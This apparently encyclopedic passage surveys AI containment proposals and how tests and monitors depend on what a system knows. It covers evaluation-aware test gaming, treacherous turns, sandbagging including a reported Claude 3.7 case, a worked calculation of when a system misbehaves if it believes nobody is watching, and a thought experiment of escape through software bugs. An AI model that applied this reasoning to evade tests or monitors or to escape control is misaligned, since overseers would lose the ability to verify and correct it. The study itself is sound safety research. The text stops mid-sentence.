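# AI containment proposals and what they assume the system knows about its containment

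## The containment proposals of 2012 to 2017

AI containment, informally called boxing and sometimes confinement, means restricting the channels through which an AI system and the outside world can affect each other. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three terms as synonyms. Between about 2012 and 2017, a small number of philosophers and computer scientists proposed ways to contain a system, to set alarms around it, or to limit it to answering questions. Their proposals concerned a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that performs at a human level or above on most cognitive tasks, with goals that its makers might not know.

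### Why contain a system

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, turned to restricted systems because the general problem of giving a superintelligent machine sound goals had proved considerably harder than expected. Babcock and colleagues (2017) named two properties that would make containment unnecessary: value learning, where the system learns what humans value and furthers it, and corrigibility, where the system helps its developers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. They wanted both, but judging by all past experience with software, they thought developers were very unlikely to get either right at the first attempt. There would then be a period in which a capable system was running and nobody could tell whether its goals were the intended ones.

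The natural next step in that period is to test the system. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, explains that this may not be safe when the system is at least as intelligent as its testers, because finding out whether it is safe to test would itself require testing it.

Babcock and colleagues base their worry on a thesis about "basic AI drives". According to this thesis, a system will usually get further towards any goal if it keeps running, improves itself and has more resources, so an advanced system will tend to adopt these subgoals even though nobody gave them to it. Such a system has reason to falsify its test results, leave dormant copies of itself in the firmware of nearby devices, and break into computers on the internet. Cutting the laboratory off from the network only addresses the last of these. Because the tests, monitoring and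 hardware would still be exposed, Babcock and colleagues asked for barriers inside the laboratory as well as around it. They did not claim that the thesis is certainly true, but wrote that even if it is false, it can serve as a sort of upper bound on the difficulty of the problem.

*Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quotes two readers who thought the worry was overdone. Brian Clegg, reviewing the book, saw no great difficulty in cutting an AI's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. Both answers assume that people notice the trouble while they can still act on it, but a system with the drives just described would try to avoid notice until people could no longer stop it. The disagreement is therefore about whether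 advanced systems will have such drives, and nobody could settle that by observation in 2014, because no such system existed.

### Boxes, oracles, tripwires and honeypots

A *box* is the set of physical and software barriers that restrict an AI system. An *oracle* is an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. The two ideas go together because a boxed system is useless if nobody may consult it, and answering questions is about the most limited form of contact that still leaves it some use.

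A *tripwire* monitors the system for signs of dangerous behaviour, ability or internal change and shuts it down if it finds any. A *honeypot* is a tempting but forbidden opportunity, such as an apparently unguarded network connection, placed where the overseers will notice if the system takes it.

### The agent the authors had in mind

Most of these designs have the same idealised machine in view, a maximiser, and it comes in two versions.

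The first maximises *utility*. A utility function assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the system ranks higher. For each available action, a utility maximiser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest sum. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* that maximises Σ P(*w* | *a*) · U(*w*), where *w* runs over the possible outcomes, P is the system's estimate of their probability and U is its utility function.

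The second version maximises *reward*, a number that the system receives from outside as a score for what it has done. A reward maximiser chooses whatever it expects to bring the highest total score. One example is the agent in *The AGI Containment Problem*, which maximises its score in a Mario video game. The difference matters for control because overseers can decide when to give reward and when to stop, but a utility function ranks outcomes whether or not anyone is still scoring the system. It can therefore give weight to events long after the system's last answer.

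In both versions, the danger comes from maximising reward, not from hostility to humans. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows this in a very small model. It treats the oracle as an agent in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions, moves between states and collects reward. The oracle starts just after a human has asked it a question and must choose one output from *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*. Most outputs end the episode with less than the maximum reward. The output *e* leads, by one route or another, to the oracle's release, which brings the maximum, so a reward maximiser chooses *e*.

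Armstrong and O'Rourke did not claim to know whether a message like *e* exists. They pointed to informal role-playing games in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the oracle players persuaded their supervisors to release them surprisingly often. These games are weak evidence about machines, and Armstrong and O'Rourke did not rely on them in the model. They included *e* as a worst case, reasoning that a design that is safe with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle determined to escape will also be safe with weaker ones.

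In this worst-case model, the oracle already has the escaping message *e* among its options and can easily identify it, so designers can't make the oracle safe by keeping it ignorant. They can only remove *e* from the options or ensure that the oracle gets no reward for sending it. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed one design of each kind. Earlier authors relied much more on the system failing to find things out.

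### The main texts in order

Several of the other proposals drew on the philosopher David Chalmers's idea of a leakproof virtual world. In a 2009 talk, reported in the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he described four ways of producing machines that go on becoming more intelligent: direct programming, brain emulation, learning and simulated evolution. He favored the last. The evolution would take place in a virtual world that humans had made and could monitor, and that world would also serve as the container. When Chalmers published the argument in 2010, he conceded that a perfectly leakproof world is impossible or at least pointless, since even observing it lets information out. He also wanted as little information as possible to leak in, including facts about humans and any hint that the world had a designer.

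Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, borrowed the term "confinement" from computer security. His paper *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) defined the "AI confinement problem" in that field's terms, reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings, and proposed a protocol for a more secure container. Babcock and colleagues later credited him with classifying levels of communication by how much information they share, and with the idea of "safe questions" to put to an AGI. In *The AI containment problem*, written for the Institute of Art and Ideas, he called long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hoped the protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

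Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published their paper in June 2012, five months after Yampolskiy's. They narrowed the subject to oracles and criticised the various methods of controlling them. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, makes the stronger claim that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AIs, but it also warns that people who consult one remain open to traps, social engineering and dependence on its answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the Oxford paper for the view that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle gives little guarantee of safety.

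Chapter 9 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the control of an AI as a principal-agent problem. In economics, this is the difficulty a principal has in getting an agent to act on their behalf when the agent has different interests and knows things the principal does not. For example, a house buyer may be unable to check an estate agent's claim about how many houses he has looked at. Some containment proposals try to reverse this imbalance, so that the principal knows something the agent does not.

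Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy then treated containment more as an engineering problem. Their 2016 paper sets out the requirements for a container that can hold an AGI during tests. Their 2017 guidelines divide the work into seven subproblems, including the threat model, the trade-off between security and usability, human factors and tripwires. They also distinguish light, medium and heavy containment, and introduce a category of information that is sensitive because the AGI must not obtain it, such as the details of the tripwires.

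Armstrong and O'Rourke published the last of these proposals in November 2017. They assumed that the box was perfect and studied the only thing it would still let out, the oracle's answers. Their counterfactual oracle earns reward for accuracy only in episodes when no human reads its answer, and their low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short list that its designers have judged safe in advance.

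### Two ways of sorting the designs

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom divided methods of controlling an oracle AI into three groups. Capability control limits what the oracle can do, whatever its goals. Motivational control tries to shape those goals. Checks and balances have several systems check one another, so that nobody has to trust a single oracle.

In his book, Bostrom kept the first two headings, renamed the second "motivation selection", and split capability control into boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. The philosopher John Danaher summarised the four for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Boxing covers physical barriers and limits on the flow of information. One kind of tripwire monitors the system's behaviour, another its abilities, and a third the content of its processing.

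Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. Bostrom's most detailed example is an AI that values only cryptographic reward tokens, which are strings of numbers that the overseers generate beforehand, store securely and destroy if the AI tries to seize them. The first token gives the AI 99% of the maximum utility it could ever have, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. The next token is therefore always worth 99 times as much as all the later ones together, so the AI would gain very little from a long plot to capture the whole supply. For this to work, the AI must always believe that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and that cooperating brings the risk below 1%.

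That condition concerns what the AI believes about its overseers. A penalty the AI does not expect will not deter it, even if the overseers are ready to impose it. Bostrom recognized part of this difficulty, noting that the AI might come to distrust the people who hold the tokens, or fear that they will be incapacitated or replaced, and take dangerous precautions. He also doubted that humans could tell whether the AI's work was good for them. Danaher found the category puzzling because incentives seem to overlap with motivation selection, which is a reasonable objection for an AI whose only value is the token.

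Stunting limits the system itself by giving it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. Bostrom argued that too much stunting would produce just another piece of dumb software, while too little would leave the system able to overcome its limits. Restricting the data is no more reliable. An AI given only facts about peptide chemistry might still infer a good deal about the world that produced them, and people are poor judges of what a set of facts implies.

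None of these papers presents capability control as a permanent solution. *Superintelligence 13* compares it to slowing down AI research, because containing one system does not stop a less careful developer from building an uncontained one. Babcock and colleagues likewise regard the container as a tool for developing and testing systems that will eventually not need it.

Both classifications sort the designs by what the overseers do, but designs under the same heading can depend on completely different beliefs and goals in the system. A data-starved system is safe only while it fails to work out what its overseers left out. An AI that works for reward tokens has to know the rules and believe that the overseers will enforce them. The counterfactual oracle can know exactly how it is scored, provided that it doesn't care about anything that happens after the episode ends. Each design should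 therefore also be examined for what the contained system must not know, or must not care about, for the design to work.

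## Ignorance, uncertainty, incapacity and indifference

Suppose a company runs an AI system that writes software. An accident of training has given the system a goal that it could further by running copies of itself on outside computers. It could send these copies through a network port in the laboratory. The overseers do not know about the goal, but they guard the port as a precaution. They could do so in four ways, each relying on a different fact about the system.

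*Ignorance* means the system does not represent the safeguard at all. The overseers attach a hidden monitor to the port, and nothing the system has seen mentions or implies it. The system tries the port as soon as it sees an advantage in doing so, and the monitor shuts it down.

*Uncertainty* means that the system knows about the safeguard but cannot tell when it applies. For example, the overseers might announce that a monitor runs on some days but not say which. The system must then weigh the prospect of escape against the risk of shutdown.

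*Incapacity* means that the system knows all about the safeguard but cannot act on that knowledge. The overseers remove the port and only let the system choose among five software patches that they have already checked. The system then has no way to send a copy, even if it understands the arrangement perfectly.

*Indifference* means that the system knows about the port and could use it, but would gain nothing by doing so. The port stays open and unwatched. The system's only objective is its score on the current task, and the overseers finalize that score before any copy could affect it.

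These safeguards fail in different ways. A single maintenance note about the hidden monitor, left in the training data, can end the system's ignorance. Uncertainty fails if the system finds evidence about which days are safe. Incapacity fails if the system has a skill or a route that the designers overlooked, and indifference fails if its goal differs from the one they thought they had installed. The hidden monitor shows the overseers what the system would do if it believed it was unobserved, whereas the announced monitor changes what the system does.

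Designs often combine several of these conditions. *The AGI Containment Problem* says a system should be unable to remove its tripwires or inspect them in detail. The first requirement relies on incapacity, and the second keeps the system ignorant of how the tripwires work. If the system did learn the details, it still could not delete a tripwire, but it could avoid setting it off. *Friend or Foe* (2025), an economic model of delegation to an AI that may want to harm its user, relies on incapacity alone. It assumes that the AI knows the true facts and the user does not, and limits the damage by restricting how much the AI's report can influence the decision.

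Words such as "know" and "want" need not imply consciousness here. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. The cars had no desires, but their behaviour depended on information about the test, and that was enough to mislead the testers.

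### What a passed test is worth

Even a test that is safe to run may reveal little about a system's goals. The argument runs as follows:

1. Overseers can learn from a test how a system will behave elsewhere only if its behaviour in the test matches its behaviour elsewhere.
2. A system that recognises the test, and has a reason to behave differently during it, may break that match.
3. The system under test does recognise it and does have such a reason.
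4. Its good behaviour in the test is therefore little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Kovařík and his co-authors reach nearly the same conclusion for an AI that is strategic, can distinguish tests from deployment (its use in the real world) and cares only about what happens in deployment. They give the example of a coding assistant that, before testing, is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on a random 1% of tasks, whether or not they were tests, it would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of passing 1,000 tests. Passing them all would then be excellent evidence that the assistant was aligned. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise every test, it will pass them all, as an aligned one would, and the odds will still be even.

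The requirement that behaviour should match is slightly too strong, because some results remain useful even if the system knows about the test. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a strategic system can hide a skill but cannot fake one, so a test still sets a lower limit on what it can do. Testers also learn something important when a system misbehaves in front of them. But a clean safety record, which is the evidence developers most want before release, loses its value.

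Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises the problem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. A system's policy gives the probability of each action after an interaction history and a signal. The system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries any information about whether an evaluation is in progress. Two hypotheses about its alignment are indistinguishable if they predict the same distribution of test results. Santos-Grueiro proves that, if policies can depend on such signals, good test results narrow the candidates only to policies that comply under those test conditions, which may include policies that behave badly everywhere else.

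Part of this holds for every finite test, since two systems can agree on all the cases tried and differ on the next one. Testers usually respond by adding cases, but this does not help if each new case carries the same signal. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt did so only implicitly. This shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a policy when someone intends it, but does not estimate how often one would arise by accident.

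Kovařík and colleagues separate two abilities that the premise about recognition covers. A system may understand in general that developers test systems like itself, or it may be able to tell when it is in a test. With only the general understanding, it remains uncertain whether it is being tested, so it needs the second ability to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Frontier models already have some of this second ability. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that they classify transcripts as tests or real use well above chance and may change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

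### Having a reason to behave differently

A system that already wants to do what its overseers want has nothing to hide when it recognises a test. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) includes a game in which a simulator may test an agent before deploying it, and an agent that prefers the good action takes it every time. A test can therefore still be useful when the system recognises it. But the overseers run the test to find out what the system wants, and they would already need to know that to judge how useful the test is.

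In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Muehlhauser (2021) quotes in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Bostrom argues that friendly and unfriendly systems will both behave well in a box, because good behaviour gets them out. He calls the unfriendly system's later change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". His argument requires that the system has goals that extend beyond the test, that the test result affects those goals, and that the system is intelligent enough to see this. If the overseers would never release the system, good behaviour would not help it get out.

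A system whose goals end with the test may still behave differently afterwards, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. According to the 2016 containment paper, systems that know they are being tested can be expected to want to pass, even if the test is for a property they lack. A system that cares only about its present score has a reason to do whatever the testers reward, but that reason disappears once nobody is scoring it.

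Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which a model's written reasoning shows both a motive to underperform on a test and the recognition that it was being tested. Claude 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, had read that a high score on a biology test would prevent its deployment. It first planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that this looked like a test of whether it would cheat and submitted the correct ones. Although it recognised the test, it did not seem to realise that anyone would read its reasoning, so the testers learned more from that reasoning than from its answers.

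A system's behaviour in tests can also differ from its behaviour in use without any intent on its part. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to prevent digital organisms from replicating quickly by checking replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in every episode except those. They did not plan this; selection removed the organisms that replicated quickly during the checks and kept the rest. Santos-Grueiro makes a related distinction between strategic dependence on test signals, which serves an objective, and incidental dependence, which comes from overfitting or poor generalisation. Test results alone cannot distinguish the two, but they are likely to cause different errors. An overfitted system may look either better or worse in tests than in use, while a system trying to win release will try to look better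 in tests.

Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's reply to the testers with a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists hold that seemingly pointless suffering may serve purposes beyond human understanding, so it is no evidence against God. Bostrom likewise holds that a seemingly benevolent AI may have plans its testers cannot see. If good behaviour can never count against this possibility, then IBM's quiz-playing program Watson or a self-driving car might already be hiding its intelligence. Danaher considers two conclusions. One is that this result is absurd, so Bostrom's idea needs revision. The other is that it is correct, so people should be far more alarmed than even Bostrom was and should stop AI research altogether.

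The argument from premises avoids most of this dilemma because it applies only to systems that meet its conditions. Nobody had grounds to think that Watson could recognise a safety test, held goals that outlasted a quiz, or could plan to conceal them. Danaher also compares Bostrom's position to David Hume's doubt that past sunrises justify belief in the next one. But a system that recognises its tests may behave differently during them, whereas the sun is unaffected by being watched. Danaher's criticism is stronger against the claim that no evidence could be reassuring. Bostrom allowed for a brief moment, the "conception of deception", when a system has first realised that it should hide its intentions but has not yet hidden them. He then argued that the system might quickly conceal this realisation too. Overseers would then need evidence other than its behaviour.

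### How uncertain a system must be

Uncertainty is the only one of the four conditions whose strength depends on a probability. Let *G* be what the system gains by misbehaving when nobody is watching and *L* what it loses by misbehaving when somebody is. Let *q* be its credence, or degree of belief, that somebody is watching. If good behaviour is worth zero, misbehaving has the expected value (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*. This is positive when

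*q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 90, the threshold is 0.1. If the system thinks it is equally likely to be watched or not, *q* = 0.5 and misbehaving is worth 5 − 45 = −40, so it behaves. Suppose it then notices a cue that is 20 times more likely when nobody is watching, such as a long queue of unread security alerts. By Bayes' rule, the odds that somebody is watching fall from 1:1 to 1:20, so *q* falls to 1/21, or about 0.048. Misbehaving is now worth about +5.2, so the system misbehaves, even though the monitoring schedule is still secret and the system is still uncertain whether anybody is watching.

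A cue nine times as likely when nobody is watching as when somebody is would have brought this system exactly to the threshold. If the overseers had first convinced it that *q* was 0.9, the cue would have had to be 81 times as likely. With a large enough prize, the system needs no cue to misbehave. If *G* rises to 1,000 while *L* stays at 90, the threshold rises to about 0.92, which is already above a *q* of 0.5. Overseers who rely on uncertainty therefore have to estimate how much the system values escape, even though they may have boxed it because they did not know its goals. They also have to recognise misbehaviour, because the system loses nothing from a violation that a watcher misses or mistakes for an honest error.

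The formula treats each occasion separately. In practice, a system that misbehaves in a test may lose every later opportunity, and Kovařík and colleagues include this in a second version of their coding example. The assistant faces 1,000 tests and then, if it passes them all, 10,000 real tasks. It cannot distinguish tests from real tasks and does not remember earlier ones, so it must choose one probability *p* of writing insecure code and apply it throughout. A misaligned assistant gets 1 for each insecure piece of code in deployment, *u* for each secure piece, and 0 if the company never deploys it. It maximises

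(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 × [*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*],

which is its chance of passing multiplied by its payoff if it passes.

If *u* = 0, the best choice is *p* = 1/1,001. The assistant then has about a 37% chance of passing and will plant about ten vulnerabilities if it does. An assistant with the same goals that could recognise tests would certainly pass and could plant 10,000. If *u* is at least 1/1,001, meaning that deployment with secure code is even slightly better for the assistant than no deployment, it never writes insecure code. If *u* = −1, it writes insecure code about half the time and is almost certain to fail the tests.

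Economists call detecting bad types *screening* and improving their conduct *disciplining*. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) prove that a developer can make either effect as strong as it likes by adding tests, if the AI cannot tell a test from the real task and the developer commits to its testing rule in advance. Without that commitment, testing helps only if the AI has imperfect recall, meaning it cannot remember which tests it has taken. The containment papers had proposed similar limits on memory for security reasons. The 2016 paper proposed that containers stop a system from storing information that persists between tests, and Babcock and colleagues suggested preventing it from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. In these later models, forgetting also keeps the system uncertain about whether it has reached deployment.

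Chen and colleagues find that screening can survive some leakage of information about which tasks are real, but their later paper with Kovařík describes a case in which it fails. On each task, the AI either sees nothing informative or finds a "smoking gun", something that could occur only in a test or only in deployment. If smoking guns are common in deployment, the AI can treat their absence as a sign that it is probably in a test. It then misbehaves only when it finds proof that the task is real, so it passes every test and adding more makes no difference. If smoking guns are common in tests and rare in deployment, an uninformative task is the best opportunity the AI can expect. It misbehaves there, and a test without a smoking gun will catch it. Developers who worry only about flaws that give their tests away may therefore overlook the more serious problem of real-world evidence that no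 test can imitate.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives an example in which a misaligned agent receives a payoff of 10 for the bad action and 1 for the good one. The possibility that it is in a simulation gives the agent an incentive to behave well at least most of the time. When there are several scenarios, however, an agent may behave perfectly in one so that it can misbehave in another after release. Good behavior with email would then be weak evidence that it will behave well with bank transfers.

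### What the containment authors assumed about awareness

Most writers who proposed containing AI expected the system to notice its containment. In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called it a grave mistake to suppose that an oracle could not deduce that other oracles exist. In his book, Bostrom considers having programmers secretly monitor an AI's code and internal workings, but writes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would realise that it might be under surveillance and adjust its thinking accordingly.

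*The AGI Containment Problem* lists subgoals much like the basic AI drives, but ties them to what a system knows. A system that knows it is being tested would aim to pass and to control the test environment, which would give it information and leverage. A system that knows or guesses that an outside world exists would aim to influence it. The paper attributes these subgoals to a wide range of possible systems, but not all.

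Some containment mechanisms assume that the system is ignorant of certain facts. Babcock and colleagues, for example, hoped to keep the details of tripwires outside the memory the system can read. They also wanted to restrict its access to psychology books, manuals for its own software and personal facts about the researchers. They knew that this resembled "security through obscurity", or relying on an attacker's ignorance of a system's design, which security engineers usually regard as weak. They argued that researchers control everything a contained AGI learns from, whereas the makers of an ordinary product cannot control what its attackers read.

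That defence fits a system trained on a small, curated dataset, but it is much less convincing for language models, which developers train on a large fraction of the internet, as Kovařík and colleagues note. Babcock and colleagues had already identified two limits to it. A system that can run experiments may work out what its environment is, as humans did. And a system meant to learn human values needs information about people's preferences, which is also useful for manipulating them. They expected this need to weaken any attempt to prevent manipulation by hiding information, and concluded that developers would have to rely more heavily on other safeguards.

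## The line between the agent and its environment

A system that has a manual or a tripwire hidden from it can still learn everything else, including that it is a program on somebody's computer. The usual mathematical model of an agent goes further and places the agent outside the world. The agent sends actions to an environment, the environment returns observations and rewards, and nothing else passes between them. The agent's program, memory and hardware are not part of the environment, so nothing that happens there can alter them.

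The *Cartesian boundary* is the assumption that the agent stands outside its environment, linked to it only by defined inputs and outputs. The name comes from René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the idea with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He may not know which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

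### Where the boundary lies in AIXI

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best-known agent of this kind. It is a mathematical definition of an ideal reward maximiser, not a working program. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible environment and gives shorter programs more weight. At step *k* it takes the action

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ 2⁻ⁿ

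where *m* is the last step that counts. Each maximum runs over the actions open to AIXI at one step, and the sum after it runs over the observations and rewards that might follow. The final sum runs over every program *q* for which

U(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ.

U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The condition means that *q*, given these actions, produces exactly these observations and rewards. A program of *n* bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight.

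Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The left button gives a reward of 1 under the short program and 0 under the long one, while the right button gives 0 under the short program and 3 under the long one. With one step left, the expected reward is 0.8 for the left button and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI presses the left button.

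The condition on U sets the boundary between the agent and its environment. The program *q* receives only the agent's list of actions, not its source code, memory or temperature. A particular *q* may describe a laboratory with a computer in it, down to each transistor, but the actions still reach *q* from outside, as button presses reach a game. In the row of maxima, AIXI chooses the best action at every step up to *m*, so the row cannot represent a step at which somebody has switched AIXI off or rewritten it.

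AIXI also could not be one of its own hypotheses, because every *q* is computable and AIXI is not. AIXItl, a version that a large enough computer could run, considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per turn. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) points out that a predictor limited in this way rules out its own existence. With *l* = 20 and *t* = 1,000, it must run about a million programs, which takes up to about a billion steps per turn. A program that simulates a world containing the predictor needs at least as many steps as the predictor, so the limit of 1,000 excludes every such world.

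### Two assumptions with one name

The designer and the agent can each assume a Cartesian boundary, and the two assumptions are about different things.

The designer assumes that the listed channels are the only ones. Whether this is true depends on the physical set-up, not on what the system believes. *The AGI Containment Problem* says developers should be able to interpret an AGI's operation as a series of pure, deterministic function calls. A pure function's output depends only on its inputs, and the function has no other effect. The paper defines a container's job as preventing departures from this model, so a container is an attempt to make the designer's assumption true.

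The agent assumes that it is not part of the world. This assumption concerns what the agent can represent. In AIXI, the assumption is built into the form of the equation, so no observation can change it.

Whether a system's listed channels are its only connections to the world is independent of whether the system sees itself as separate from the world. A system in a perfect box, whose only output is a line of text, may have read its own specifications and know which room it is in. This is close to the worst case that Armstrong and O'Rourke study. AIXItl running on an ordinary server is the opposite case. Its model of the world doesn't include the server as the thing that computes its choices, yet the server gives off heat and radio signals, and anyone in the room can unplug it.

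Even a bug inside the program can break the designer's assumption. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes a hypothetical AGI made of two components that pass data to each other. If one of them has a buffer overflow, a common bug that lets oversized data overwrite nearby memory, the AGI could run code of its own just by "thinking certain thoughts".

### Crossing without knowing

The same paper uses the example of its score-maximising AGI playing Super Mario Brothers to answer whether a system that did not know it was contained would stay inside.

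1. The AGI starts with running and jumping, then explores everything else its button presses can do. Some of the effects are bugs. To the AGI these are as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours.
2. It uses the bugs. Human players have already used them to create objects, skip levels and run arbitrary code on the console.
3. Running code lets it set the score to 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, which the paper gives as the largest number that fits in the game's four-byte score field.
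4. That may not be the highest score available. The Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets AI programs play Atari games, copies the score into a larger number format before showing it to the player. With a similar set-up here, an AGI that found a further flaw could run code on the host machine and obtain a much higher score.
5. The AGI is now running code on a server. Depending on how people have configured the server, it may discover humanity, the internet and other games of Mario with low scores.

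The agent learns where it is only at the fifth step, after it has left two restricted environments. Until then it has used only its listed output, the buttons, and the designers were wrong about what those could do. An agent that, like AIXI, cannot represent itself as part of its environment could follow the same route, since one of its environment programs may describe a game inside a console inside a server. The only difference is that it would not recognise one of the server's processes as itself.

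The last step of this thought experiment is weaker than the others. A system whose only goal is to raise its own score has no reason to improve anyone else's game, so the last step requires a goal that covers Mario scores in general. The paper acknowledges that the result could be harmless. But the earlier steps require only a system that searches for higher scores and a bug it can exploit.

A search process can cross the line between an agent and its environment without any model of the world. Soares cites an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002), who used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search instead produced a radio that used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. The experimenters had not listed radio as an input, and the search did not represent inputs, experimenters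 or containment.

An agent that leaves only itself out of its model of the world can still represent its overseers, so it can cross the line deliberately as well as by accident. Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) that, given enough data about when people press its reward button, AIXI would learn about those people and conclude that its best policy was to seize the button and neutralise anyone who tried to stop it. Soares expects such an agent to appease its programmers while it looks for a way to overpower them. In a related result from 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that some advanced reward maximisers would take direct control of their own inputs, as described in MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013).

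### The anvil problem

An agent that leaves itself out of its model is also less competent. In the *anvil problem*, an agent like AIXI runs on a real computer and drops an anvil on that computer to see what will happen. Bensinger presents the argument as a dialogue. One side makes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's case, with Bensinger's additions, and the other is a fictional defender of AIXI named Xia.

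According to *The Problem with AIXI*, the agent has no desire to die, but it also has no way to represent death. If all its experience comes from a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory after an anvil lands on it. If it has noticed that its camera lens gets dirty, it may expect a clearer view with the camera gone. Its closest hypothesis to death is an environment program that stops producing output. Bensinger told one reader that such a program represents everything ending, not a world that continues without the agent.

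Xia first proposes a sensor that scans the agent's own transistors. Bensinger replies that AIXI could predict every reading and still never conclude that damage to the transistors would change how it chooses. AIXI treats the readings like any other input, and its equation fixes how it chooses. Xia then suggests that engineers punish the agent by reducing its reward whenever it begins to lift the anvil. That would teach the agent which actions its engineers consider dangerous, but it might correctly predict that they would not notice an unfamiliar danger. It could also learn that punishment comes only when somebody is near the button, and then go back to the cliff edge when nobody is there.

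Another possible repair is to connect the agent's output to its source code, so that its actions can change the code. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* states that the result is no longer AIXItl. According to a response on the same page, the agent would likely do badly, because it starts without a good model of self-modification and would probably replace itself with a useless successor.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) reports that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but in general not the value of those it does not take. An agent that has never dropped an anvil on itself may therefore stay wrong about what would happen, and it could not learn from trying because the anvil would destroy it.

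One reader of Bensinger's post objected that his own children would have killed or maimed themselves in just this way if their parents had not watched them, so humans do not start out with the understanding that AIXI lacks. Bensinger agreed that a realistic view of oneself might not be enough for safety, and added that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI eventually developed a concept of death. A second reader imagined an AIXI agent spread over machines in several places. After losing one machine, it would find that it could no longer see or act there, and might learn to protect the rest without any idea that it was mortal. In *Anvil Problem*, Fox also notes an argument that the problem may disappear in practice if one redefines what AIXI does after a history containing actions it would not have chosen. These are reasons to doubt that AIXI would drop the anvil, but its hypotheses still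 do not include AIXI itself.

Soares's *Heating Up game* is an example that does not depend on what the agent might learn. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X breaks the box open and takes all ten, but the agent must first reverse a hash, which requires an enormous amount of computation. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The reward is therefore 1 for P, 10 for X and 0 for overheating. An agent that computes X slowly and stays cool should receive 10, and one that computes it quickly and overheats should receive 0. But in Hutter's framework both agents send the environment the same symbol, X, and nothing else distinguishes them to the environment, so no environment program can express the game.

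The anvil problem might suggest building systems that cannot represent themselves as a safety measure. Bensinger doubted that such systems could improve themselves enough to be either very dangerous or very useful, so anyone who wants a capable system has a reason to make it able to represent itself. But he also noted that a realistic view of the world would give the agent the basic AI drive to keep itself running, which is a reason to keep people away from its off switch as well as to avoid anvils.

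### Agents inside their world

An *embedded agent* is part of the environment it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, an embedded agent. She has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else. Researchers have tried to develop the kind of theory for agents like Emmy that AIXI provides for agents like Alexei.

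Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, did it in two stages. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that the agent will actually have, which may be different. An external computer of unlimited power still does the agent's thinking. In the second stage the environment does that too, and the value of a history becomes

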